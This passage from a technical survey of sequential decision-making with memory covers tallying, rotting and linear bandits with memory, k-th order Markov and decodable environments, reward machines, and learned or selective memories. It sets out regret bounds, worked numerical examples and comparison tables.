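3. Use these estimates to calculate the average reward of every remaining candidate, and discard those that are clearly worse than the best.
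4. Start the next round with twice as many repetitions.

The learner loses little reward by exploring because it plays only sequences that survived the previous rounds. Some counts may be rare in all the remaining candidates. Their estimated rewards are then unreliable, but they have little effect on any candidate's average because the counts are rare.

The regret is at most of order (m + 1)K√T, up to logarithms. No learner can guarantee less than order √((m + 1)KT), because some tallying bandits are at least as hard as finding the best arm in an ordinary bandit with about (m + 1)K arms. For K = 2, m = 10 and a million steps, the two rates are 22,000 and about 4,700. Both grow as √T, whereas an adversary that changes the rewards over time can force regret of order T^(2/3), even when the learner is compared only with constant actions.

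This guarantee does not bound computing time. With two actions and a million steps, the algorithm starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to list. The algorithm also requires m as an input. If the learner has only an upper bound on m, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible value and drop the copies that do badly. The regret is still of order √T, but it grows faster with K and the upper bound.

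### Weighted counts and an unknown memory length

A plain count treats a play from m steps ago the same as one from the previous step. *Weighted Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Igoe and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted count instead, so that recent plays can matter more. In its basketball example, the current shot has weight 1, the shot before it 1/2 and the one before that 1/4, and a player's expected reward is a third of the weighted count. A player who takes the second and third of three shots therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 on the last one, compared with about 0.42 for a player who takes the first and third, even though both have taken two shots.

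Regret can again grow exponentially in m if the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Every pattern of past plays then has a different total, so the reward function can be zero for all patterns but one. With two actions, this is the combination lock again, and regret is at least of order min(2ᵐ, T)/m.

The paper therefore adds a condition called *repeated exposure optimality*. It requires one action that, after enough repetitions in a row, gives at least as much reward as any action can give after any history. The waiting example satisfies this condition because B eventually gives a reward of 1, but the alternating example does not. The paper motivates the condition with research on darts, where a player's first throw is less accurate than the following ones and even a short break brings the inaccuracy back.

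Under this condition, the learner needs only the reward that each action settles to when repeated. It plays an action for a while and ignores the rewards, then plays it for equally long and records them. It eventually drops the actions that are clearly worse. If M is a known upper bound on the memory length, the regret is of order √(KT) + (m + M)K, up to logarithms. The memory length now adds to the regret instead of multiplying √T, and the algorithm is fast.

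With two actions, m = 10, M = 100 and a million steps, the terms that involve memory add up to about 1,100. The other term has a constant factor of 800, so at 95% confidence the bound is uninformative for about the first 9 million steps. If the condition holds only up to an error α, the bound rises by αT.

The learner needs M. In the waiting example, a learner that has played B a hundred times without a reward cannot tell whether m is 200 or B is never rewarded. Malik, Igoe and colleagues prove that sublinear regret requires some upper bound on m, and that regret must grow at least in proportion to that bound.

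### Rotting and rising bandits

Some models count an action's plays over the whole past. In a *rotting bandit*, an action's reward falls with each play and never recovers, so the memory is as long as the run. The lower bound for tallying bandits implies linear regret for memories this long, but that bound covers problems where reward can rise and fall with the count in any way. Malik and colleagues explain in their review of this work that assuming rewards only fall is enough to make regret sublinear.

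Under this assumption, a learner gains nothing by planning ahead. Suppose successive plays of A give rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and successive plays of B give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. A greedy learner that knows these values collects 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in four steps, which are the four highest values in the two lists. Because each list is in falling order, the learner never has to take a lower reward first to reach a higher one.

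In a *rising* or *improving bandit*, playing an action raises its later rewards by smaller and smaller amounts. The greedy policy can fail for the same reason as in the waiting example. The known guarantees are also weaker. Malik and colleagues report that these guarantees require noiseless rewards and that the average regret may approach zero arbitrarily slowly.

In a *congested bandit*, an action's reward falls with the number of times it was played in a limited window of recent rounds, so it recovers when the learner stops playing that action. The best known regret bound is of order √(mKT), which matches the lower bound for tallying bandits, but the algorithm that achieves it is again too slow for practical use.

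### Linear bandits with memory

Tallying bandits treat each action separately, whereas in many problems one action also changes the rewards of similar ones. A viewer who has just watched three comedies may be tired of comedies in general. A *linear bandit* describes each action by a vector a of d features, with length at most 1, and its mean reward is the inner product of a with an unknown vector θ. In a *linear bandit with memory*, the mean reward is

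⟨a, A(s)θ⟩,

where s is the list of the last m actions and A(s) is a d × d matrix. The function that turns s into this matrix is the *memory map*. The learner knows the memory map and has to learn only the d numbers in θ.

Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, study a memory map introduced by Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi:

A(s) = (I + Σ xxᵀ)^γ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the last m actions x. Suppose each action has a single feature with value 1. If the learner has played an action k times in the last m steps, its reward is multiplied by (1 + k)^γ. With k = 3, the reward falls to a quarter for γ = −1 and quadruples for γ = 1. Negative values of γ therefore produce rotting, positive values produce rising, and γ = 0 gives an ordinary linear bandit. An action with several features feels the effect in each feature it shares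 with recent actions.

### A greedy policy that knows the parameters can lose linearly

In a linear bandit without memory, a learner that knows θ should always choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Ann and colleagues give two examples with m = 1 in which this policy has linear regret.

In the rotting example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 if the learner did not play it at the previous step, and 2^γ (1/8 for γ = −3) if it did. Action 2 always gives 0. The greedy policy always plays action 1, since 1/8 is more than 0, and earns about 125,000 over a million steps. Alternating between the two actions earns 500,000, because each play of action 2 returns action 1's reward to 1.

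In the rising example, action 1 gives a reward of 0.1 at first and 0.2 when repeated. Action 2 gives about 0.995 if the learner also played it at the previous step, and 0 otherwise. The greedy policy again always plays action 1, for a total reward of about 200,000 over a million steps, while always playing action 2 gives about 995,000. This example replaces the identity matrix in the memory map with a matrix that gives action 2 no initial reward. With the identity matrix, the greedy policy is optimal in the rising case.

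A learner with sublinear regret has to take into account how its actions change later rewards.

### Playing fixed blocks

Clerici and colleagues have the learner repeat blocks of m + L actions, and treat each block as one choice in an ordinary linear bandit. The first m actions of a block replace everything in the memory, so the rewards of the last L actions depend only on the block itself. The learner ignores the first m rewards and looks for the block whose last L rewards have the highest total.

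The best sequence of actions contains some stretch of L steps whose average reward is about as high as that of the whole sequence. A learner can copy this stretch and the m actions that preceded it, then repeat the whole block. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most the first m rewards of each block, which add up to mT/(m + L) over T steps, plus at most L at the end of the run. With m = 10 and L = 990, the total loss is at most 1% of T plus 990.

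The extra L corrects a small error in the original proof, which assumed that some stretch of L steps must have an average reward at least as high as the overall average. Ann and colleagues give the counterexample of three steps with rewards 2, 1 and 2. The overall average is 5/3, but both stretches of two steps average 3/2. They also state a lower bound, due to Clerici and colleagues, which shows that block policies cannot avoid the loss of order mT/(m + L) in some problems.

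Longer blocks reduce this loss, but the learner updates its estimate of θ only between blocks. In the analysis by Clerici and colleagues, the regret from estimation errors is of order Ld√T. Balancing L√T against T/L gives blocks of about T^(1/4) steps and total regret of order √(dm)·T^(3/4).

Ann and colleagues show that the same algorithm does better than this analysis suggests. At the start of each block, the algorithm has a *confidence set*, a set of values that very likely contains θ. The earlier proof measured uncertainty as if the learner had also gained information from the actions already played in the block. Keeping the confidence set valid under that measure required enlarging it by an amount that grows with L.

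The new proof leaves the confidence set unchanged and bounds the difference between the two measures of uncertainty separately. Data from one block reduce the uncertainty in later blocks, so these differences add up to an amount that grows with L but only logarithmically with T. As a result, L no longer multiplies √T. With blocks of about √(mT/d) steps, total regret is of order

√(dmT) + d√T.

This rate treats the size of the matrix A(s) as a constant. That is accurate in the rotting case, but in the rising case A(s) can grow with m, which increases the bound.

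### How much the starting memory can matter

The term √(dmT) arises because a run contains about √(dT/m) blocks, and each loses up to m steps of reward. In *Bellman-Centric Learning*, Liu and Jia remove this term by replacing the blocks with a plan that depends on the current memory and rarely changes.

The argument uses a *finite-memory span lemma*. The *span* is the largest difference in optimal long-run total reward between two starting situations, which here are two records of the last m actions. Suppose one learner starts from the better record and plays optimally, and another starts from the worse record and copies the first learner's actions. After m steps, both have the same last m actions, so only their first m rewards can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is therefore at most m.

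The waiting example reaches this limit. A learner whose last m actions were all B receives 1 immediately, while one whose last action was A must first play B for m steps without reward. The lemma holds for any reward function of the last m actions and the current one, including the combination lock's. It limits how much reward a learner can lose by starting from a bad record, but not how much it can lose while finding out which actions are good.

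### Changing the policy rarely

When the learner changes its policy, its last m actions may still suit the old one. By the lemma, it loses at most about m units of reward each time. The learner can therefore keep the total loss from these changes low by changing its policy only a few times, and it can do this without learning much more slowly.

Liu and Jia's algorithm, RSM-LinUCB, works as follows:

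1. Estimate θ from all the data so far, and compute an optimistic reward for every combination of memory and action. As in UCB, the optimistic reward is the estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty.
2. Find the plan with the highest total optimistic reward over the long run, taking into account how each action changes the memory.
3. Follow this plan, and keep recording rewards, until the data contain substantially more information than at the last update. Then return to step 1.

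The algorithm measures information by the determinant of a matrix that adds up the features of all the actions played so far, as modified by the memory. It updates its estimate when this determinant has doubled since the last update. Until then, the uncertainty about any action is at most √2 times what it would be with an up-to-date estimate. The determinant can double only about d log T times during a run, so the algorithm makes few updates.

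For rewards between −RS and RS, where R bounds the size of A(s) and S the length of θ, the regret is of order

dRSm + dRS + σd√T,

up to logarithms, where σ is the size of the noise. The memory length no longer multiplies √T. The table compares the three rates for d = 10 and a million steps, with R = S = σ = 1 and without constants and logarithms.

| m | Clerici and colleagues: √(dm)·T^(3/4) | Ann and colleagues: √(dmT) + d√T | Liu and Jia: dm + d√T |
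|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316,000 | 20,000 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 42,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,160,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 |

The missing logarithms matter in a run of a million steps. With d = 10 and the settings of Liu and Jia's experiments, the proof allows up to 173 policy updates. Ann and colleagues use about 316 blocks when m = 100, but only about 100 when m = 1,000, which is fewer than the maximum number of updates. The advantage is clear in longer runs, such as 100 million steps with m = 100, where there are about 3,200 blocks and at most 240 updates.

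With all constants included, Liu and Jia's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that regret is below about 206,000 for m = 100, R = S = 1, σ = 0.25 and a million steps. Memory accounts for about 49,000 of this bound.

### Why some memory cost remains

Liu and Jia also prove a lower bound of the same order. In their construction, described earlier, only one of d directions gives a reward, and only after the learner plays it m times in a row. Testing a direction therefore takes m steps, and tests of different directions cannot overlap. The learner needs about dm/2 steps on average to find the right direction, and loses up to RS in reward at each of those steps.

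For d = 10, m = 100 and R = S = 1, the proved regret due to memory is at least 450, about a hundredth of the corresponding part of the upper bound. The two bounds grow in the same way with d, m and T, but they leave a wide range for the actual regret.

The effect of memory on regret is additive only if a longer memory does not add unknown parameters. In a tallying bandit it does add them, which is why memory multiplies √T in the lower bound of √((m + 1)KT). One can write a tallying bandit as a linear bandit with memory by giving each combination of action and count its own feature. The learner can calculate the counts from its past actions, so it knows the memory map. But d is then (m + 1)K, so the term d√T becomes (m + 1)K√T, the same rate that Malik and colleagues obtained.

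### Clicks, ratings and other nonlinear rewards

A linear model fits rewards such as clicks poorly, because they are either 0 or 1. A *generalized linear bandit* passes the linear score through a known increasing function, such as the S-shaped logistic function, to obtain the mean reward. Where this function is nearly flat, large differences in score cause only small differences in reward, so the learner needs more data to estimate θ. The parameter κ, which is 1 divided by the function's smallest slope, measures this difficulty. For the logistic function with scores between −5 and 5, κ is about 150.

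Ann and colleagues give an algorithm, GLBM-SCB, with regret of order

√(mT) + d√T + √κ·d²(mT)^(1/4) + κd².

The two terms that grow fastest with T do not contain κ, but the other terms can be larger for a long time. With d = 10, m = 100 and κ = 150, the first two terms add up to 20,000 after a million steps, while the third is about 123,000. The third term falls below their sum only after about 1.4 billion steps.

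The bound also assumes that a warm-up phase ends quickly. During warm-up, the learner repeats an exploratory block until its data cover every direction of θ well enough. Liu and Jia point out that the warm-up could last the whole run if the available actions give too little information about some direction.

Their own version for nonlinear rewards has no warm-up phase. In the logistic case, its regret is of order dm + d√T + κd², up to logarithmic factors, which comes to about 26,000 in the same example. A lower bound matches the first two terms, but it is not yet known whether the κd² term is necessary.

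### Experiments

Both papers compare their algorithms with earlier ones in simulations. Ann and colleagues report that GLBM-SCB earned more than a greedy policy that knew θ, in both a rotting and a rising environment with logistic rewards. The difference was larger in the rising environment, where accepting lower rewards early improves all later rewards. GLBM-SCB also earned more than the original block algorithm in a rotting environment with linear rewards.

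Liu and Jia's main simulation resembles the waiting example. Each of its ten actions gives no reward until the learner has repeated it m times, with m between 100 and 1,000. Over a million steps, RSM-LinUCB had at least 61% less regret than every other algorithm tested, including both block algorithms and one that ignored memory. In a second simulation, with a continuous range of actions and a memory that builds up gradually, it had about 53% less regret than the best alternative.

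The first of these environments suits the new algorithm particularly well, since every change of action loses m steps of reward. The comparison also disadvantages the original block algorithm when m is large. If its formula for L gives zero or less, Liu and Jia set L to 1, so the algorithm learns from only one reward per block.

Two further tests use data from language-model services, which save computation by storing earlier work in a cache. In the first, the learner chooses which beginning of a prompt to keep in the cache, and its reward is the amount of text that later requests can reuse. Each round lasts ten seconds, and each choice stays in effect for the current round and the next 180, or about half an hour. Liu and Jia found that the learner had at least 20% less regret than the other algorithms on a record of 12,031 real requests.

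In the second test, the cache stores complete answers, and the learner's reward depends on how long the cache can serve requests without an error or a call to the model. This reward is nonlinear, and the version of the algorithm for nonlinear rewards had at least 46% less regret than the alternatives. Both tests simulate the learner's decisions and use only three random seeds each.

### What the learner must know and compute

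The low regret of these algorithms depends on two demanding assumptions. One is that the learner can find the best plan. For the block algorithms, this means finding the best of all possible blocks, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with two actions and blocks of 1,000 steps. Ann and colleagues suggest using gradient methods in practice, but their regret bound assumes an exact search, and they leave the effect of an approximate search to future work.

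RSM-LinUCB has to plan over all Kᵐ possible memories. Liu and Jia prove that policy iteration, a standard method, is accurate enough after about 2T ln T rounds of improvement. For a million steps, that is about 28 million rounds, each covering every memory, and the learner has to repeat the calculation at every update. Fewer rounds may be enough, but with ten actions and m = 100, there are 10¹⁰⁰ memories, too many for even one round.

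A shorter description of the memory can make planning feasible. In the main simulation, the learner needs only the last action and how many times in a row it has been taken, which gives about 1,000 states for m = 100. In the cache experiments, only the set of stored items matters, so the learner can find a good set, then refresh its items in turn. These planners also approximate the optimistic rewards, and this approximation can increase the estimation part of the regret bound by a factor of about √d.

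The other assumption is that the learner knows the memory map. If it doesn't know m or γ, Ann and colleagues suggest running one copy of their algorithm for each plausible pair of values and choosing among the copies with a UCB rule, which gradually eliminates copies that earn little reward. The true pair must be among the candidates.

A learner that knows only the memory map's length can use the linear model by giving every combination of m + 1 actions its own feature. The map is then correct by construction, but d rises to K^(m+1), which is 2,048 for K = 2 and m = 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, σ can be as large as 1/2, and at that value the term σd√T alone exceeds a million after a million steps.

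## Environments whose observations depend on the last k steps

When reward depends only on the learner's own recent actions, the learner can ignore everything else it sees. A robot with a camera cannot do this, because its next image depends on its position and speed, and it has to infer its speed from earlier images.

In a k-th order Markov environment, each observation depends only on the last k steps of observations and actions. The learner no longer knows in advance how each action will change its memory, so it has to learn which observations follow. A mistake can also reduce reward for far more than k steps, as in the Heaven and Hell example. The finite-memory span lemma no longer holds, so theorems need another limit on how much reward a mistake can lose. Some assume that the environment restarts every H steps, and others assume that the learner can get from any situation to any other.

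### How the number of parameters grows

The count is simplest when the learner watches a process without acting on it. In a Markov chain with N symbols whose next symbol depends on the last k, there are Nᵏ possible recent strings. Each needs N − 1 probabilities, because the N probabilities add up to 1, so the total is (N − 1)Nᵏ. With k = 3, this is 8 for two symbols and 9,000 for ten. The formula appears in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026).

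In that paper, the learner's predictions do not influence the sequence, so every step is informative. When the learner acts, the next observation also depends on its last k actions, including the current one. With K actions, there are (NK)ᵏ combinations of the last k observations and actions, each with N − 1 probabilities and a mean reward to learn. For N = 10, K = 2 and k = 4, that makes 160,000 combinations and 1.6 million numbers, and each further step of memory multiplies the number of combinations by 20. The learner also has to choose actions that produce the combinations it wants to learn about.

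### Windows that reveal a hidden state

Often there are many possible observations but the situation behind them is simple. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, study *m-step decodable* POMDPs, in which a short window, consisting of the last m observations and the m − 1 actions between them, determines the hidden state. Their m counts the current observation, so it corresponds to k here, and k = 1 means that the current observation is enough. The learner does not know the rule that maps windows to states.

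A single image may show a robot's position but not its velocity, while two or more recent images show both. Many practical algorithms therefore combine the last few observations into one input, a technique called *frame stacking*.

If the window determines the hidden state, the next observation depends only on the window and the current action. A k-step decodable environment is therefore k-th order Markov, except that its rules may vary with the step number within an episode. Conversely, any k-th order Markov environment is k-step decodable if we treat each possible window as a separate hidden state. The definition of k-step decodability is useful when the number of hidden states, S, is much smaller than the number of windows.

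Some policy that uses only the window is optimal even among policies that use the whole history. A learner with such a policy has a short memory, but its planning horizon still extends to the end of the episode.

The simplest algorithm treats each window as a state and runs an MDP algorithm on these states. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, it finds a policy within ε of the best after about (NK)ᵏ/ε² episodes, times a power of H and logarithmic factors. With N = 10, K = 2, k = 4 and ε = 0.1, this is 16 million episodes before including those factors.

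### The combination lock in episodes

Efroni and colleagues prove that some k-step decodable environments require at least order Kᵏ/ε² episodes. Their example resembles the combination lock of Malik and colleagues, but it restarts every k steps. The learner begins in a good state. At each step, one secret action takes it to the next good state, and every other action takes it to a bad state, where it stays until the episode ends. It gets a reward only if it avoids the bad states until the end.

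The observations contain no information here, but the environment is still k-step decodable because the learner's actions so far determine whether the state is good. A learner that doesn't know the secret actions has to try the sequences one by one, as in a bandit with Kᵏ arms. If rewards are noisy, detecting an advantage of ε takes about 1/ε² tries of each sequence. With two actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 100,000 episodes for k = 10 and 107 billion for k = 30. A similar factor can appear in regret. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) proves that when feedback is more restricted than usual, no learner can guarantee regret better than K^(H/2)√T over T episodes.

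The lower bound contains Kᵏ but not Nᵏ, so it doesn't show that having more possible observations makes learning harder. Efroni and colleagues describe another algorithm that replaces the factor Nᵏ with a power of K^H, which can be smaller when episodes are short. For example, with N = 100 observations, K = 2 actions, k = 4 and H = 10, Nᵏ is 100 million and K^H is 1,024. They conjectured in 2022 that a learner needs neither factor, only Kᵏ and a polynomial in the other quantities.

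### Learning when observations are too numerous to list

If observations are images, a learner may never see the same window twice. It needs a way to generalize, and Efroni and colleagues assume that it has a class of candidate *value functions*. Each candidate predicts the future reward for every window and action. Their algorithm, m-GOLF, repeats these steps:

1. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one that predicts the highest total reward at the start of an episode.
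2. For each step h, run one episode. Take the actions that the chosen candidate rates highest until k steps before the end of step h, then act at random through step h. Record the window, the action, the reward and the next observation.
3. Discard candidates whose predictions are inconsistent with these data. A candidate's prediction at one step should be close to the reward plus its own prediction at the next step.

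At the end, the learner picks one of the policies it has used at random.

The random actions are the main change from GOLF, an earlier algorithm for environments where the current observation reveals the state. If a policy looks at earlier observations, its actions can depend on information about the past that the hidden state does not contain. Many proofs in reinforcement learning assume that the past and future are independent given the state, so they fail here. For k = 2, Efroni and colleagues construct an environment where the established algorithm OLIVE needs at least order N samples. Random actions remove the dependence on earlier observations, but they match any particular sequence of k actions with probability only 1/Kᵏ, so the learner needs about Kᵏ times as much data.

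The number of rounds needed is of order H²KᵏS/ε², multiplied by a measure of the size of the function class and by logarithmic factors. N doesn't appear in the bound. With H = 20, K = 4, S = 100 and ε = 0.1, H²KᵏS/ε² is 16 million for k = 1 and about a billion for k = 4. Each round has 20 episodes. When the hidden state follows a linear model with d features, d replaces S.

The guarantee requires the class to contain the true optimal value function. It also requires a second class containing every function the learner gets by adding the expected reward to a candidate's prediction for the next step. Efroni and colleagues could not remove this second condition. The theorem bounds the amount of data required but not the computing time, and the first step of each round searches through all remaining candidates.

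### Finite windows and finite memory

A learner that remembers only the last k steps has a finite memory, because those steps have finitely many possible contents, but a finite memory can also store something other than the last k steps.

Suppose a light flashes at most once, and after the flash, one action gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. Two memory states, "no flash yet" and "flash", are enough to predict this reward, but a window of the last k steps is not, however large k is. After k steps the flash drops out of the window, which then looks the same as if the light had never flashed.

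Windows can also require a very large number of memory states. In one example, each observation is a random bit, and the learner receives a reward of 1 if its action matches the oldest of the last k bits, including the current one. Any two different windows differ in at least one bit, and that bit determines the reward once it becomes the oldest. A memory that gives the correct reward at every step must therefore distinguish all 2ᵏ windows. If it gets the current bit separately, it must still distinguish every combination of the other k − 1 bits, which takes 512 states for k = 10 and about 537 million for k = 30.

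A *reward machine* is a finite memory of this kind, attached to an otherwise ordinary MDP. It has Q states, and at each step it receives a label listing the events that just occurred, such as "picked up the card". The label and the machine's current state determine the distribution of the reward and the machine's next state. The observations follow an MDP, so only the reward depends on the more distant past.

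*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that takes laundry to a washing machine. The robot needs an access card, and it gets a reward after it has done the washing and returned the card and the basket. At the washing machine, it can't decide what to do from its position alone, because it also has to know whether it has the card and the basket, however long ago it collected them. The example uses a *probabilistic* reward machine, whose transitions are random. Starting the washing machine succeeds with probability 0.95 if the robot has the card and 0.01 if it doesn't.

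### Regret bounds for reward machines

If the learner can see the machine's state, the machine state and the observation together form the state of an ordinary MDP with QN states. UCRL2 then has regret of order DQN√(KT), up to logarithmic factors, where D is the *diameter* of this MDP, the expected number of steps needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart.

This algorithm learns each observation's transitions separately for every machine state, although they are the same in all of them. The algorithm of Bourel and colleagues, UCRL-PRM, combines these data and estimates the machine's own transitions separately. Let E be the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. The regret is then of order

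D√((N²K + Q²E)T),

again up to logarithms. With 100 observations, four actions, eight machine states and E = 4, the factor in front of D√T falls from 1,600 to about 200. For D = 100, the bound drops below T after about 400 million steps, compared with 26 billion for UCRL2.

A variant with tighter confidence bounds does better if each action can lead to only a few observations. With three possible next observations and two possible next machine states, the factor in the example is about 36. But this bound also has a term of order DQ²N²KE, which is about a billion here even ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound is uninformative for at least that many steps.

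If the machine's transitions are not random, the diameter can overstate the difficulty. Bourel and colleagues consider a machine whose states form a ring. The learner can move only to a neighboring state, and only when it sees a particular one of the two observations. If that observation has probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the previous one was, the learner waits about 10 steps for each move. With 20 machine states, the diameter is about 101 steps. An error in the estimated transitions has a much smaller effect than the diameter suggests, because the next machine state is always the current state or one of its two neighbors, and the learner can get between any two of these in about 21 steps on average. The leading term of the improved bound uses this smaller distance in place of the diameter.

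No learner can guarantee regret below order √(DNKT) in every such environment. This bound has no separate Q term, but D grows at least in proportion to Q in the environments used to prove it. If the smaller distance is as large as D, the upper bound for UCRL-PRM exceeds this lower bound by a factor of about √(DN).

These bounds assume that the learner can get from any combination of machine state and observation to any other. The flash example violates this assumption because the machine can never return to "no flash yet". An action that reset the machine would fix this, but a window would still fail because the time between the flash and the reset has no limit.

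The learner must also see the machine's state, so someone must already have decided which events are worth remembering. Bourel and colleagues leave the case of a hidden machine state to future work. In a related model, the *regular decision process*, the automaton is hidden and may also affect the observations. Bourel and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for this model had no polynomial bound on the data it needs, and that the first online algorithm to have a polynomial bound needs a prohibitively large amount of data under that bound.

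### Remembering only the observations that matter

*Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) compares the order of an environment with the number of observations a learner has to keep. The order, k*, is the length of the shortest window that determines the distribution of the next observation and reward, whatever the learner does. The number to keep, κ, is the smallest number of stored observations, including the current one, with which some policy is optimal.

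In their main example, the learner sees a green or red signal, which indicates the correct turn at a junction, and then walks down a grey corridor to that junction. If the corridor has L steps, k* is L + 2 but κ is only 2, because the learner needs just the signal and the current observation. In a second version, the learner can also move back and forth, so it may stay in the corridor for any length of time. This makes k* infinite, while κ is still 2.

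Adaptive Stacking stores a fixed number of observations and lets the learner choose which one to discard when a new one arrives. The learner treats this choice as an additional action and improves it by reinforcement learning, as it does its other actions. Frame stacking is the special case in which the learner always discards the oldest observation.

With only two observations stored, the learner can turn correctly but cannot tell how far it has walked. If the corridor has three steps and the discount factor is 0.9, three different histories leave the same two observations in memory, with true discounted values of 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9. The learner assigns all three their average, about 0.81. This estimate is wrong for at least two of the histories, but the best action is the same in all three, so the policy is still optimal.

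Whether such errors prevent learning depends on how the learner estimates value. Some algorithms estimate it by averaging the total rewards they actually receive. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm converges to an optimal policy with a window of k* observations, it also converges to one with κ selected observations, as long as the class of policies is rich enough.

Other algorithms, including Q-learning, update each estimate using their own estimate for the next step. For these, the proof requires *value consistency*, meaning that all histories with the same memory contents have the same value under the current policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that this condition holds in tasks where only reaching a goal gives a reward. But as stated, the condition appears to fail in their corridor example, where the three histories have different values. Without discounting,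 all three would have the value 1 and the condition would hold.

In the experiments, Q-learning with two selected observations earned as much reward as a learner whose window covered the whole corridor. A learner that stored the two most recent observations did much worse in long corridors. In four other tasks, including a Rubik's cube task where the learner sees one face at a time, selecting observations also worked better than keeping the same number of recent ones.

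In another test, learners trained on a maze of length 16 had to solve one of length one million. The learner with two selected observations always turned correctly. Learners with a window of 16 inevitably failed, because their window cannot contain a signal from a million steps earlier. But the first learner's success shows that it learned a rule that works for any length.

The designer has to choose the memory size, and most of these experiments used the known value of κ. Learning what to keep also gets harder as the delay grows. With the memory size held constant, the signal was missing from memory for more steps in longer mazes.

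### Windows that are too short or too long

In the copying example, suppose the learner has to repeat the bit it saw five steps earlier, so k = 6. It knows that exactly one of the two actions gives reward 1, but it learns the right action separately for each possible window. The first time it sees a window, it guesses and loses 1/2 reward on average. After that, it knows the right action for that window.

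| Window length | Possible windows | Average loss over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | Up to 32 | 500,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 322,000 |

A five-bit window does not include the relevant bit, and the other bits give no information about it, so the learner earns 1/2 per step however long it runs. A learner with a 20-bit window does almost as badly over a million steps, but it stops losing reward once it has seen every possible window. Over ten million steps, it loses about 524,000 in reward, while the learner with a five-bit window loses 5 million.

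Regret therefore grows linearly if the window omits something that matters, while an excessively long window adds a finite amount of regret that can grow exponentially with the extra length. A slightly long window is the safer choice for a long run, but for a short run, a very long window can be nearly as bad as one that is too short. Selecting observations doesn't help in this example, since every bit eventually matters and κ equals k*.

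In the robot-arm task of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the target moves every 50 steps and is visible only for the first two steps after each move. After a million training steps, a learner with four selected observations did better than one with a full window of 50. Longer windows also take more computation. In a *transformer*, a neural network that compares every pair of inputs, the computation needed to choose an action grows with the square of the window length, so a window of 50 needs about 156 times as many comparisons as a memory of four observations.

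If a learner's window is too short, its estimates can stop changing without being correct, so the problem may go undetected. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe an existing test for this problem, which compares value estimates that use the learner's own later estimates with estimates that use only actual rewards. They report that the difference is zero if observations reveal the full state and positive in POMDPs.

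### Learning the memory by policy gradient

A designer who knows neither the right window nor the right machine can let the learner develop its own finite memory. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a fixed number of memory states and two adjustable rules, one that sets the next memory state from the current one, the last action and the new observation, and one that selects an action from the memory state. The environment may depend on the whole history in any way.

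The ASMPG algorithm adjusts its rules for updating memory and choosing actions to increase total reward. After each batch of episodes, it makes each choice of memory state or action more or less likely depending on the rewards that followed. A memory update that led to high rewards becomes more likely, even if it doesn't help predict the next observation. Earlier methods usually train the memory to predict observations, which may require remembering many details that have no effect on reward.

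Kar and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of expected reward falls in proportion to H^3.5/√n over n episodes of length H, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the episode length therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed for the same guarantee by 128. When the gradient is near zero, small changes to the rules make little difference to expected reward, but the policy may still be far from optimal.

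The corridor with the colored signal shows why this matters. Suppose the learner has two memory states. Let x measure how strongly the memory depends on the color, and y how strongly the turn depends on the memory, both between −1 and 1. If the two colors are equally likely, the probability of a correct turn is

1/2 + xy/2.

At x = y = 0, the learner ignores the signal when it updates its memory and ignores its memory when it turns. Changing either rule alone has no effect, because the learner must both store the color and use it to turn correctly more often. The gradient is therefore zero, although the learner turns correctly only half the time and could always do so. A small random change to both rules may be enough to escape this point, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Kar and colleagues leave the conditions for reaching a globally optimal policy to future work.

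They compared ASMPG with two methods that train the memory to predict, using five small tasks and ten random seeds. The tasks included a maze in which different places look the same and a machine whose wear the learner cannot see. ASMPG earned more reward in all five tasks, although its results fluctuated considerably in some. It also had the highest median when each method was judged by its best result during training, but that comparison favors methods whose results fluctuate widely.

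## Influence that fades gradually instead of stopping

Suppose a heated room loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute. Then 0.9ʲ of any heat added j minutes ago remains. After an hour, less than 0.2% is left, but the amount never reaches zero, so no finite m satisfies the definition of memory length.

In environments with *fading dependence*, the whole past matters, but older events matter less. Three things can fade. The first is the influence of the learner's own actions, as in the heated room, where a mistake keeps lowering rewards by smaller and smaller amounts. The second arises when rewards follow a random process, whose present state predicts its later states less well the further ahead they are. Researchers call this *mixing*. The learner cannot affect the process, so mistakes do no lasting damage, but successive rewards are correlated and carry less information than independent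 rewards would. The third is the influence of the guess a learner must start from when it tracks a hidden state through noisy readings. Later readings may make that guess irrelevant, and the question is how much of the history the learner has to keep.

### How long a window has to be

Suppose that changing the action taken j steps ago changes the current reward by at most ρʲ, for some ρ between 0 and 1. If we keep only the last w actions, counting the current one, the actions we ignore can change the reward by at most

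ρʷ + ρʷ⁺¹ + … = ρʷ/(1 − ρ).

The environment therefore behaves like one with memory length w − 1, up to this error. The table lists the window needed for two error levels under geometric fading and under slower, power-law fading.

| Influence of an action j steps ago | Window for an error of 0.01 | Window for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ʲ | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99ʲ | 917 | 1,146 |
| 1/j² | About 100 | About 1,000 |
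| 1/j^1.5 | About 40,000 | About 4,000,000 |
| 1/j | No finite window | No finite window |

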